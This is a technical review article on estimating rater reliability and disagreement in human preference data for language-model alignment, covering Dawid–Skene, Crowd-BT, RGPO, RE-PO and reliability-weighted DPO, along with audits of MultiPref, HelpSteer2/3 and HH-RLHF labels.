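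Rater 3's lean towards A explains much of this. A vote for A from rater 3 multiplies the odds for A by only 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, while a vote for B divides them by 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Rater 1's high score comes from siding with the majority, and nothing in the table shows that rater 1 read the responses more carefully.

Bayesian versions of the model also put priors on the matrices. This has much the same effect as the beta prior above, in that the estimate for a rater with few labels stays close to what the developer assumed in advance. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that the exact probabilities are often intractable to compute, so these versions rely on random sampling or approximation.

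### One number per rater

The Dawid–Skene model doesn't allow for close comparisons, on which even a good rater may pick the worse response. Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues published in 2013, builds them in by combining rater reliability with the Bradley–Terry model. In Crowd-BT, as Bugakova and colleagues describe it, the probability that rater k prefers A to B is

η_k · σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − η_k) · σ(r(B) − r(A)).

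The number η_k measures the rater's quality. At 1 the rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, at 0.5 the votes are random, and at 0 the rater's preferences are reversed. A vote for the worse response counts heavily against a rater if the gap between the two responses' scores is wide, and much less if it is narrow.

A single number can't describe the direction of a rater's bias. Suppose a rater always picks the longer response, and the longer response is better half the time. The estimate of η will be close to 0.5. When η is 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 whatever the scores, so this rater's votes will have almost no effect. Bugakova and colleagues criticize Crowd-BT for treating biased raters as random ones and learning nothing from their answers.

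Dropping a rater who judges only by length loses little information, but dropping one like rater 3, who is right 70% of the time overall, loses more. A version of the Dawid–Skene model that describes each rater with a single number gives each of rater 3's votes a weight of 0.85, whichever response it favours. On the comparison with votes B, A, A, the two votes for A then have a combined weight of 2.23, against 2.20 for the vote for B. The label stays A, with a probability of 0.51 instead of 0.44.

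The full confusion matrix revealed rater 3's bias only because A was always the longer response. If the developer assigns the names A and B at random, a preference for length lowers the rater's accuracy equally on both and looks like carelessness. To detect it, the developer has to name the responses by length or add length to the model as a feature, as Bugakova and colleagues do with screen position. Both methods fail if all the raters have the same bias, because the estimates of the correct labels will then be biased too.

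### RGPO: Dawid–Skene followed by weighted training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the Dawid–Skene model to language-model training. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), reduces every vote to one of three answers: first response, second response or tie. Each rater has a three-by-three confusion matrix, in which a rater who tends to avoid choosing has a high probability of reporting ties. After EM converges, RGPO takes the most probable true answer as the combined label and excludes from training any comparison whose combined label is a tie. A rater's reliability score q is the average of the matrix's three diagonal entries, which are the probabilities of a correct report for each true answer.

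The second stage decides how much each comparison counts in the DPO loss:

1. Set aside the tie votes, which Huang and colleagues regard as indifference and not as opposition.
2. Add up the q scores of the raters on each side and divide by their total. This gives a reliability-weighted share P for one response and 1 − P for the other.
3. Compute the entropy H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P). It is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote.
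4. Set s = 1 − H and multiply the comparison's DPO loss by ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where λ is a constant, by default 1.

Suppose three raters with q scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 choose A and a fourth with 0.5 chooses B. Then P is 2.1 / 2.6 = 0.81, s is 0.29, and the weight is 0.64. A unanimous vote would have a weight of 0.88 and an even split 0.50. By this formula, the most contested comparison still counts 57% as much as a unanimous one, so the method reduces the weight of contested comparisons less than its description suggests.

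A rater whose answers had nothing to do with the truth would have a q of one third, and would still count about half as much as the average MultiPref rater, whose q is 0.65. A log-odds rule would give that rater no weight. The quantity s measures how one-sided the votes are, regardless of which side they favour. If the first stage overrules a majority, as in the toy table, a larger majority against the chosen label can therefore raise that label's weight.

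RGPO also requires rater identities. MultiPref includes them but HelpSteer2 doesn't, so for HelpSteer2 Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of labels as if it were one rater. They found consistent differences between the six positions and take this as evidence that the positions carry information. However, the resulting scores are for positions, and one position may contain labels from several people.

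### RE-PO: the language model as another rater

Unlike RGPO, Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization (*RE-PO*; Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model being trained to assess the raters. It starts from the same formula as Crowd-BT but takes the scores from that language model, as DPO does. Crowd-BT suits a fixed set of items that appear in many comparisons, but most responses in RLHF data appear only once, so their scores have to come from a model that can generalize from other responses.

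Let p be the probability that the current model assigns to a rater's reported preference, and η the rater's estimated reliability. The E-step computes the probability that the label is correct:

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

For a reliability of 0.8 and a model probability of 0.3, this is

w = 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63.

In log-odds, the rater contributes 1.39 and the model contributes −0.85. Their sum, 0.54, corresponds to a probability of 0.63. The model's log-odds are added in the same way as an extra rater's would be. If the model's probability for the label falls below 0.2, its contribution outweighs the rater's and w drops below one half.

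In the M-step, the language model trains on the soft-label loss, with w as the soft label for the reported preference, and each rater's η becomes the average w of that rater's labels. In practice, Cao and colleagues start η at 0.9 and move it a tenth of the way towards the new average after each batch. Early in training, when p is close to 0.5, w is close to η and the method only softens all the labels. Later, if w falls below 0.5, training pushes the model towards preferring the response the rater rejected.

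RE-PO treats every preference label as a separate training example. If three raters choose A and a fourth chooses B, the weight w on the fourth rater's label depends on the other three votes only through what the model has learned from them. If the model could fit that label in isolation, repeated rounds would raise w from 0.63 to 0.87 and then 0.96, and the label would never look suspicious. RE-PO therefore relies on generalization, because a label stays suspicious only if training on other comparisons keeps pushing the model toward the opposite choice.

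Cao and colleagues prove that repeated updates can bring η to the rater's true reliability. The result assumes unlimited data and a model whose probabilities match the true preferences exactly and aren't all equal to one half. It holds for any starting value of η strictly between 0 and 1. They show that an update leaves η unchanged when it equals the true reliability. The likelihood of the labels, as a function of η, has a single peak, so no other value has this property and the updates move η towards the true reliability.

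The method assumes that the model used to assess the raters already matches the true preferences. This is a strong assumption, because such a model would have nothing left to learn from the raters' labels. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to treat incorrect labels as reliable. They started with models already trained to follow instructions, which makes this less likely but doesn't ensure that the models' preferences are unbiased. Their main training data have no rater identities, so they assigned every label to one virtual rater. The single η then works as an overall error rate, and labels differ in estimated reliability only because of the model's own probabilities.

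### One weight per comparison

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, a paper from October 2026, drop the rater altogether and give each comparison its own reliability w. The probability of the reported label is

w · p + (1 − w) · (1 − p),

which is Crowd-BT's formula with η attached to the comparison. At w = 1 training is ordinary DPO, at 0.5 the label has no effect, and at 0 it is reversed.

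If every label has its own unknown weight w, the model could give a low weight to any label that contradicts its predictions, so Luo and colleagues penalize low weights. With u = −log w, the penalty is λu − u²/(2a) until u reaches aλ, and aλ²/2 after that. It rises steeply at first, which keeps w at exactly 1 for labels that match the model's predictions or contradict them only mildly. It then levels off, so the penalty for discounting a completely reversed label is finite.

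To set the weights, Luo and colleagues divide each score gap by a measure of how widely the gaps vary. In their language-model experiments, a label keeps full weight unless the gap contradicts it by more than 0.85 of these units. At 2 units, the first update sets w to 0.66. If the unscaled gap is also 2, the label has about a tenth of the effect on the model that it would have under DPO. Suspected labels kept weights above one half, so these settings did not reverse any label outright.

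The same number therefore means different things in the three methods:

| Method | What has a weight | Effect of a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| RGPO | A combined label | Trains towards the label at half strength |
| RE-PO | One rater's label | Trains towards no preference between the responses |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | The label on one comparison | None |

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any such method can work with one label per comparison. If reversed and correct labels are equally common, even a developer who knew the true scores would misjudge whether a given label was reversed with probability at least 1 / (1 + e^|d|), where d is the score gap. That is 25% for a gap of 1.1 and 5% for a gap of 3. Finding every reversed label among n comparisons requires gaps of around log n or more, which is 9.2 for 10,000 comparisons. Hardly any real comparisons have gaps that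 large. On a close comparison, a contrary label may be a mistake or an honest answer, and the developer needs more labels to tell which.

In experiments, the weighted method handled random errors better than plain DPO. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on 19,852 comparisons after reversing 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random. They then used a reward model to compare its responses with those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels. Plain DPO on the corrupted data won 46%, 42% and 35% of the time, while the weighted method won 53%, 54% and 55%. But the weighted method also won 53% with no labels reversed, so some of its advantage doesn't come from detecting reversed labels. It flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11–13% of the untouched ones.

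Weighting was less effective when errors followed a pattern, and it removed little of the resulting bias. Luo and colleagues simulated label reversals that depended on a feature irrelevant to the true preference. The weighted method reduced the overall estimation error from 0.67 to 0.53, compared with 0.17 for a fit to the correct labels. The error in the direction of the estimated preferences, which determines how the model ranks responses, fell only from 0.59 to 0.57, compared with 0.15 with correct labels.

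### Four kinds of confidence

Papers use "confidence" for at least four different quantities.

One measure of confidence is what raters say about their own answers. MultiPref's raters said they were absolutely confident in 69% of their labels, fairly confident in another 27%, and guessing randomly in less than 1%. These raters' preferences diverge so often that many of them must have been confident when they disagreed. Ratings of how much better one response is, like those on HelpSteer3's scale, measure something different, because a rater can be quite sure that a difference is slight.

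Response time is easier to collect because software can record it automatically, but it is ambiguous. A quick answer could mean that the better response was obvious or that the rater didn't read either one. A slow answer could mean that the choice was hard, the text was long or the rater was interrupted.

Vote share measures how a panel split. With four raters and no option to vote for a tie, it can take only five values, so it roughly estimates how a larger group would split. The estimate becomes more precise as the panel grows.

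A statistical model's probability, such as the E-step's output, estimates how likely the label is to be correct if the model's assumptions hold. It can be far from the vote share. Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose A and the model puts each rater's reliability at 0.6. The vote share is 0.60, but the model's probability that A is better is 0.9997. The higher figure is right if the raters are trying to identify a fact and err independently. If the question is which joke people prefer, the model's probability is close to 1 even though 40 of the 100 raters preferred the other joke.

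### How the estimates go wrong

Estimating a rater's reliability takes many labels. With three possible answers, each rater's confusion matrix has six free entries. A Dawid–Skene model of MultiPref's 227 raters therefore estimates 1,364 numbers, including two for the prior, from 41,844 labels. That averages about 31 labels per number, but some raters contributed very few labels. Huang and colleagues found that most raters with reliability scores below 0.4 had labelled too little for a stable estimate.

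EM can also settle on the wrong solution. Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable as before, but the algorithm may stop at a local peak, so the result depends on the starting point. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) reports better results when the first estimates come from patterns in the raters' joint answers than when they are random. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a few known answers can reduce the errors. Starting from majority labels normally avoids label switching, but if most raters share a mistake, the first estimates will contain it. Reliability-weighted DPO also has a mirror-image solution, in which every label and every weight is reversed. Luo and colleagues avoid it by starting from an ordinary DPO fit.

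Hard comparisons distort the scores too. If the E-step puts the probability of A at one half, any vote for A or B counts as half wrong, so a rater who sees mostly such comparisons will look unreliable. Huang and colleagues argue that their method doesn't unfairly penalize raters who happen to get many ambiguous comparisons, but this seems too optimistic. Some extensions of the model also estimate how difficult each comparison is, but they have to learn even more parameters from the same labels.

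Shared errors make the probabilities overconfident. In the previous section's example of a misleading cue, if all five raters agree, a model that treats them as independent estimates a 0.8% chance that they are wrong, when the true chance is 8.4%. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a remedy that sorts raters into groups with correlated answers and treats each group's shared view as one noisy vote. This could help if, say, half the raters had the same training, but it can't if everyone falls for the same cue, because there is then only one group.

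The most serious problem for preference data is that a consistent dissenter looks just like an unreliable rater. Suppose raters belong to a larger and a smaller group whose preferences match on half of the comparisons and are opposite on the other half, and every rater reports their own group's preference 90% of the time. EM will normally treat the larger group's preferences as correct, so members of that group get an estimated accuracy of 0.9. Members of the smaller group get 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is no better than chance, so their log-odds weight is zero. If three people from the smaller group and two from the larger group label a disputed comparison, a plain majority would usually side with the three, but the weighted vote counts only the two.

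RE-PO can go further and train the model against the dissenter's answers. With a reliability of 0.5 and a model probability of 0.1, w is 0.1, so nine tenths of the label's weight goes to the response the rater rejected. When Cao and colleagues applied the method to MultiPref, most raters scored close to 1 but some scored much lower, with both language models and all four starting values they used. They conclude that the method had identified noisy raters. But they also describe the low-scoring raters as those whose labels are systematically inconsistent with the model's evolving preferences, which fits a careful rater with unusual tastes as well as it fits a careless one.

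## How often raters disagree, and why

A statistical model can't distinguish a careless rater from a careful one with unusual tastes. It would help to know which causes more of the disagreement in real data, but few datasets allow a check. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, considered four for an audit and could use only two, because PRISM has one rater per conversation and the main public version of HelpSteer2 contains only combined scores, not individual ratings. *Diverging Preferences* analyses MultiPref's labels alongside HelpSteer2's individual ratings, which its researchers obtained and released.

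### How often preferences diverge

The researchers count a comparison as diverging if its raters favour different responses and at least one of them has more than a slight preference. MultiPref's raters stated how strong their preferences were. HelpSteer2's raters instead scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, so the researchers used the difference between a rater's two scores, treating one point as a slight preference and anything larger as a clear one.

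| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diverging comparisons | 39% | 24% |
| Clear preferences in both directions | 11% | 15% |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

HelpSteer2 has fewer diverging comparisons than MultiPref but more direct conflicts between raters, and the rates depend partly on how many raters labeled each comparison. If each rater independently has an 80% chance of choosing the better response, three raters will split on 48% of comparisons and four will split on 59%. MultiPref always has four raters. HelpSteer2 averages 3.4, and its developers added two raters when the first three differed by more than two points, which gave contested comparisons more chances to diverge.

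### What raters disagreed about

The researchers read 100 diverging comparisons from each dataset and listed ten causes. The percentages are shares of diverging comparisons, and they add up to about 160% because one comparison can have several causes.

| Cause | What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the prompt to follow | 20% | 22% |
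| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether the request calls for caution | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model can do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
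| Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether a mistake exists, or how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

The choice of prompts explains some of the differences between the columns. MultiPref includes prompts that Anthropic collected to test harmlessness, while over 95% of HelpSteer2's prompts come from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. Raters will seldom disagree about refusals if a dataset contains few dangerous requests.

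More than 75% of the disagreements involve matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than mistakes. If so, adding raters would often measure a split without resolving it. For example, one HelpSteer2 prompt reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response describes itself as a server, while the other prints a database prompt and waits for input. A hundred raters could establish which reading is more popular, but both would still be valid. Standard reward models nevertheless favor one response about as strongly when raters disagree as when they agree.

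The evidence for the causes is weaker than the evidence for the rates. Three of the researchers assigned causes by hand to 50 further comparisons from each dataset. Their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58, counting only identical sets of causes as agreement, so they disagreed fairly often about the causes. They also inferred the causes from the responses after the fact. Two responses nearly always differ in length, so length is usually available as an explanation for a split vote. To show that length caused the split, a researcher would have to change the length and see whether the raters then agreed. If a rater skims the longer answer and misses its best point, the rater has made a mistake, but a researcher could still attribute the disagreement to "verbosity".

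The verbosity figures partly weaken the earlier concern that raters share a bias towards length. Raters may prefer longer responses on average, but if individuals often have opposite preferences about length, some of their votes will cancel out.

Raters can also disagree over two responses that they would both accept. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark responses as acceptable or not, with three responses and three participants per prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the responses were each accepted by at least two of the three participants. Chua and colleagues see this as a sign that several cultural viewpoints coexist and that picking a single winner hides them. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if those acceptances had been distributed at random, about 81% of prompts would have shown the same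 result. The 79% is therefore not evidence of cultural differences, though the participants' written reasons may be. It does suggest that forcing raters to choose between two acceptable responses can create an apparent conflict.

### How filtering raises agreement

When NVIDIA began collecting ratings for *HelpSteer2*, raters' agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.465. The team then clarified its guidelines, for example on how to judge a response when the instructions are unclear, and kept only the three closest ratings out of up to five. Its vendor reviewed every rating at least twice and removed ratings from people it distrusted or who often disagreed with others. Kappa rose to 0.706. The team then dropped about 10% of the samples because their remaining helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points, and kappa reached 0.791. In total, the team and its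 vendor excluded about half of the ratings they had collected.

HelpSteer2 gave raters clearer guidelines and kept only the three closest ratings, so we can't tell how much of the rise in agreement to 0.706 came from each. Clearer guidelines can make raters more reliable, but keeping the closest ratings doesn't change anyone's judgement.

HelpSteer2-Preference gives a cleaner test because Wang and colleagues calculated kappa before and after filtering the same labels. They kept only pairs whose three closest labels spanned at most two points, the limit described earlier for HelpSteer3, and then dropped those whose average rounded to zero. The right-hand column below shows how the same filters would affect labels from three raters who picked at random among the six options from −3 to +3.

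| Stage | Kappa, real labels | Kappa, random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 0.489 | 0 |
| After the limit on spread | 0.843 | 0.83 |
| After dropping averages near zero | 0.878 | 0.86 |

If three raters answer at random, only 60 of the 216 possible sets of answers span two points or less. All three raters prefer the same response in 54 of those 60, so the labels that remain after filtering agree closely even though they contain no information about the responses.

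The real raters were clearly not answering at random. Their kappa was 0.489 before any filtering, and the limit on spread removed only 10% of comparisons, where three random raters would have lost 72%. But a kappa of 0.84 or 0.88 after filtering can't show this, because useless raters would have scored nearly as high. (With five raters, the limit never removes anything. At least three of the five must be on the same side, and labels on one side span at most two points.)

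Wang and colleagues calculated HelpSteer3's kappa of 0.89 from labels that had passed the same limit on spread. The dataset's raters may well have been better, since NVIDIA required relevant degrees for science questions and work experience for code, but we can't tell from the 0.89. Reliability depends on what another rater from the same pool would say before any filtering.

Even differences in kappa within HelpSteer3 are hard to interpret. Kappa is 0.857 for the multilingual comparisons and about 0.90 for the rest. A different vendor supplied the multilingual raters, who gave more labels near the middle of the scale. When labels vary less overall, the same gap between two raters' labels lowers kappa more. A rough calculation from the published spreads suggests that raters' labels were about as close together on each multilingual comparison as on the others.

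Filtering can mislead later researchers who use the published labels. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) tested whether strong preferences predict agreement in HelpSteer3. They set aside one rater's label, kept the cases where the remaining raters favoured the same response, and checked whether the held-out rater did too. The held-out rater agreed in 96.35% of cases when the others' preferences were weak and in 100% when they were moderate or strong. Khorasani and colleagues caution that these figures apply only where the other raters already agree.

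Another problem is that the 100% follows from HelpSteer3's own filter. If two raters answer +2, a third who answered −1 would be three points away, and the filter would have removed either that label or the whole comparison. A published label can contradict the other two only when both give the weakest preference, as in +1, +1 and −1. As expected, all of the roughly 118 contradictions in the test fall in the weak group. Strong preferences may well be easier to reproduce, but testing that would require the unfiltered labels.

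### The same responses, judged in two ways

Some comparisons might be ambiguous no matter how developers ask raters about them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* with 720 comparisons from Anthropic's data and 33 graduate students. Two students judged each comparison twice. Once they scored each response separately from 1 to 5, and once they chose the better response and said how much better it was.

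Dsouza and Kovatchev found that the format made little difference to overall agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for the separate scores and 0.43 for the preferences with their strengths. They found no support for the common belief that preferences give cleaner data. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found a modest advantage for preferences in judgements of images. With five raters, kappa was 0.373 for direct preferences and 0.306 for preferences inferred from separate ratings. Taste in images may differ from judgements of text, but the result is a reason not to assume the two formats are equal for every task.

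The format changed individual answers much more. The preference Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred from a student's separate scores matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as an answer. Direct choices by two different students matched 59% of the time. The gap was somewhat larger in kappa, at 0.50 for the same student and 0.40 for different students.

Dsouza and Kovatchev call a judgement ambiguous if the two students were at least three points apart. The ambiguous sets from the two formats overlapped by only 0.25, on a measure where 1 means identical sets. They conclude that very few comparisons are ambiguous in themselves, and that ambiguity depends mostly on the question asked. This conclusion is stronger than the data support, because with two students per comparison, a gap of three points is partly luck, and the sets wouldn't fully overlap even if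 the same comparisons were always the hard ones. Still, two unrelated sets of this size would overlap by roughly 0.11 to 0.15, so 0.25 isn't far above chance.

Combining the labels from both formats gave four labels per comparison. Overall agreement, measured with a relative of kappa called Krippendorff's alpha, rose only from 0.44 to 0.45. It fell from 0.72 to 0.55 on comparisons that had looked clear, and rose from −0.69 to −0.11 on those that had looked ambiguous. We'd expect some of this from chance, because if a developer selects comparisons on which two people happened to agree, further labels will usually agree less. The change of format probably contributed too, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

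### Experts and crowdworkers

MultiPref's creators hired two experts and two crowdworkers for each comparison and assumed that raters within a group don't vary. Jha found that the two experts gave different labels 50.1% of the time. Some of these disagreements are between a tie and a vote for one response. About 26% of MultiPref's labels are ties, according to *ResponseRank*.

When each group has two raters, a developer needs a rule for splits before comparing the groups' majority labels. Jha avoided this by using only the 2,885 comparisons on which the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers. The experts and crowdworkers gave different labels on 23.6% of these and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. For 246 comparable cases from MT-Bench, a benchmark that both its authors and recruited experts had judged, the figures were 30.5% and 8.5%.

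Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum, because comparisons on which both groups are unanimous are probably easier than the rest. The other rows below use all 10,461 comparisons, with various rules for choosing a group's label when its two raters disagree. For example, "A, then B, then tie" means that the group's label is A if either rater chose A.

| Rule for a split pair | Labels differ | Opposite winners | Models that change rank |
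|---|---|---|---|
| None (unanimous groups only) | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Count every split as a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| A, then B, then tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| B, then tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A, then tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

The 2.5% and 9.2% figures both refer to the same 265 or so comparisons, divided by different totals. If every split counts as a tie, two groups can pick opposite winners only when both are unanimous. The 29.8% figure is largely a result of the rule used to assign each group's label. For example, if one expert votes A, the other votes B, and both crowdworkers vote B, the rule labels the experts' choice A and the crowdworkers' choice B. The comparison then counts as a reversal, even though three of the four people chose B.

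Chance could produce the 9.2% even if experts and crowdworkers had the same preferences. If all four raters came from one population, never reported ties, and independently chose the better response with probability 0.82, two raters would disagree 30% of the time, well below what Jha found among experts. When the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the pairs would choose opposite winners about 9% of the time. Randomly reassigning MultiPref's raters to the two groups would show how many reversals to expect by chance, and only an excess over that number would point to a difference between experts and crowdworkers.

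### Why the ranking didn't change

Jha also used the labels to rank the six models that wrote the responses. The experts' and crowdworkers' rankings were identical on MultiPref, and the two groups' rankings on MT-Bench were identical too. Reversals can leave a ranking unchanged because they partly cancel out. If a model appears in 1,000 comparisons and 92 reverse, 50 in its favour and 42 against, its win rate rises by only 0.8 percentage points.

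In MultiPref, switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the six win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. Two models swap places only if their shifts differ by more than the gap between their win rates. Jha estimates that the difference in shifts has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so two models have a 5% chance of swapping if they are 4.3 points apart and a 38% chance if they are 0.8 points apart.

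Larger rankings have more models in the same range. Jha calculates that, if the models are evenly spaced, the chance that at least one changes place is 28% for six models, 86% for ten and 99.97% for twenty. These figures assume that the shifts are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, but six models are too few to provide much evidence for either assumption.

Jha supports the calculation by resampling MultiPref's comparisons, which also displaced a model 28% of the time. This match is weak support, because the calculation assumes models four points apart, whereas the real gaps are 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Under the same assumptions, the pair 0.8 points apart has a 38% chance of swapping, so the chance for the whole ranking must be higher than 28%. Jha's formula gives about 60% for the real gaps. The general argument still holds, since closely spaced models are easier to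 reorder, but the exact probabilities deserve little weight.

Jha suspects that reward models are more exposed than rankings because they learn from individual labels. That is possible, but a reward model also averages over many comparisons, so random reversals may partly cancel there too. Jha did test language models as judges, and on MultiPref three of them agreed with the crowd's majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts'. A developer who reports how often a judge "agrees with humans" should therefore say whether those humans were crowd workers or experts.

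### Checking labels against reward models

Anthropic's HH-RLHF has one label per comparison, so nobody can measure agreement between its raters. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) instead compared its labels with the scores of eight leading reward models.

| Reward models that agree with the human label | Helpfulness data | Harmlessness data | All data |
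|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

Yeh and colleagues treat the top two rows, about a quarter of the dataset, as a sign of unreliable feedback. To find out what had gone wrong, they drew 40 comparisons from each row and asked three new raters to judge them and explain their answers. The raters could also say that both responses were good or both were bad.

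Some of the original labels were plainly wrong. When one user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the original rater preferred a response that suggested asking the dog what it needed over one that recommended a bed and toys. Yeh and colleagues looked at labels that all eight models and most of the new raters rejected, and attributed 64% of them to mistakes like this. Even if that share held for every label that all eight models rejected, such mistakes would make up only about 4.5% of the dataset.

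Mistakes explained only 2% of the cases in which the new raters disagreed among themselves. Most of the others involved different thresholds for a good enough response (37%), different criteria (29%) or questions of taste (28%). These results fit the causes assigned by hand in *Diverging Preferences*. Here the researchers had the raters' own explanations, though for a small sample.

In many harmlessness comparisons, both responses were also bad. For instance, both might explain how to cheat in an exam. The original raters had to choose one, so more votes would give a more precise estimate of which bad response people pick when forced to choose. Yeh and colleagues recommend adding a "both are bad" option so that developers can remove such comparisons.

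Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a committee of reward models may not match true human preferences. The models were trained on preference data, often from sets such as UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, as Wang and colleagues point out. Models with similar training can share a bias towards long or confident-sounding responses, so eight of them may provide far less evidence than eight independent judges. If every model disagrees with a label, that is a good reason to check it again, but reversing it without checking would replace the rater's judgement with the models' output.

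### What one round of votes leaves open

An audit that starts from disagreements misses every comparison on which all the raters made the same mistake. Disagreements are also hard to interpret. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that a label can reflect a stable preference, a weak one that depends on the context, or no preference at all.

Suppose that two raters disagree on 32% of comparisons. At least three explanations fit:

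- **Random mistakes.** One response is better, and each rater independently misses this 20% of the time.
- **Firm tastes.** On every comparison, 80% of people firmly prefer one response and 20% firmly prefer the other.
- **Arbitrary choices.** On 64% of comparisons nobody has a preference and everyone picks at random, while on the rest everyone agrees.

Larger panels can reveal arbitrary choices. Four raters would split evenly on 24% of comparisons if disagreement came from arbitrary choices, but on 15% if it came from random mistakes or firm tastes. No panel size can separate mistakes from tastes, because both produce the same distribution of votes. Knowing who cast each vote helps only if the same raters repeatedly agree with one another. The difference matters because majority voting would recover the right answer if raters had made mistakes, but would discard a firm minority preference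 if their tastes differed. Asking the same raters again would distinguish the two, provided they don't remember their first answers. Raters who make random mistakes would change their answer on 32% of comparisons, while raters with firm tastes would never change it.

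## Whether the same rater gives the same answer twice

Real disagreement is probably a mixture of noise and lasting differences between people, and repeat ratings can show how much each contributes. Suppose rater i chooses response A with probability p_i every time, whatever the rater answered before. Averaged over raters,

disagreement between raters − disagreement within raters = 2 × the variance of p_i.

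Subtracting the rate at which raters contradict their own earlier answers from the rate at which two raters disagree measures lasting differences between people. If two raters disagree on 32% of comparisons and raters contradict themselves on 20%, lasting differences account for the other 12 percentage points.

Asking a rater the same question twice can't separate mistakes from arbitrary choices, since both can change from one occasion to the next. It also can't show that a lasting difference between raters is a matter of taste, because a rater who is always swayed by a confident tone will repeat the same mistake.

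### A retest after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) has the most direct evidence on preference labels. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One response in each pair drew on stored facts about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same response in 51 (68%).

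Some of the other 24 answers may not have been reversals, since participants could also answer "about the same", as they did in 18% of the study's comparisons. Someone who answered at random the second time, choosing "about the same" at that rate, would have matched the first answer 41% of the time.

Participants made a different choice nearly a third of the time when they repeated a comparison, even though they were judging responses to their own questions and were probably the best authorities on what they wanted. However, no two participants judged the same comparison, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement between raters is noise.

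Participants repeated 74% of the choices they had called "much better" and 59% of those they had called "slightly better". The researchers therefore kept only the strong preferences for their reward model, which left 291 of 673 labels. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six, so it is weak evidence for dropping more than half the data. The weak preferences also seem to contain some information, since participants changed only 41% of them.

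### Similar prompts, different scores

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should find out whether raters have preferences at all before deciding how to combine their labels. They looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets, which contain scores rather than direct choices between responses. PRISM's raters scored responses from 1 to 100, and PluriHarms' 100 raters scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They used software that compares the meanings of texts to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

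Neither percentage measures how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses. In most of the other pairs, people gave different scores to different answers to the same question, as raters should.

PRISM's scoring method makes such pairs common. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), participants first scored responses to their prompt from up to four models, then two more responses from their favourite model at each later turn. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues use the same similarity threshold but count 43,933 similar pairs instead of 683, and find 54.9% of them inconsistent. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports 8,011 conversations. Four opening responses form six pairs, so the opening turns alone could supply about 48,000 pairs. The 54.9% may therefore mostly reflect how differently people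 rated different models.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. Its 673 pairs of scores come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected the two prompts in four of those pairs to receive different scores, for example because one asked for more graphic cruelty. By the definitions in the appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs of scores differed in the expected direction.

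The better evidence comes from the three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. A rater's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average scores | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
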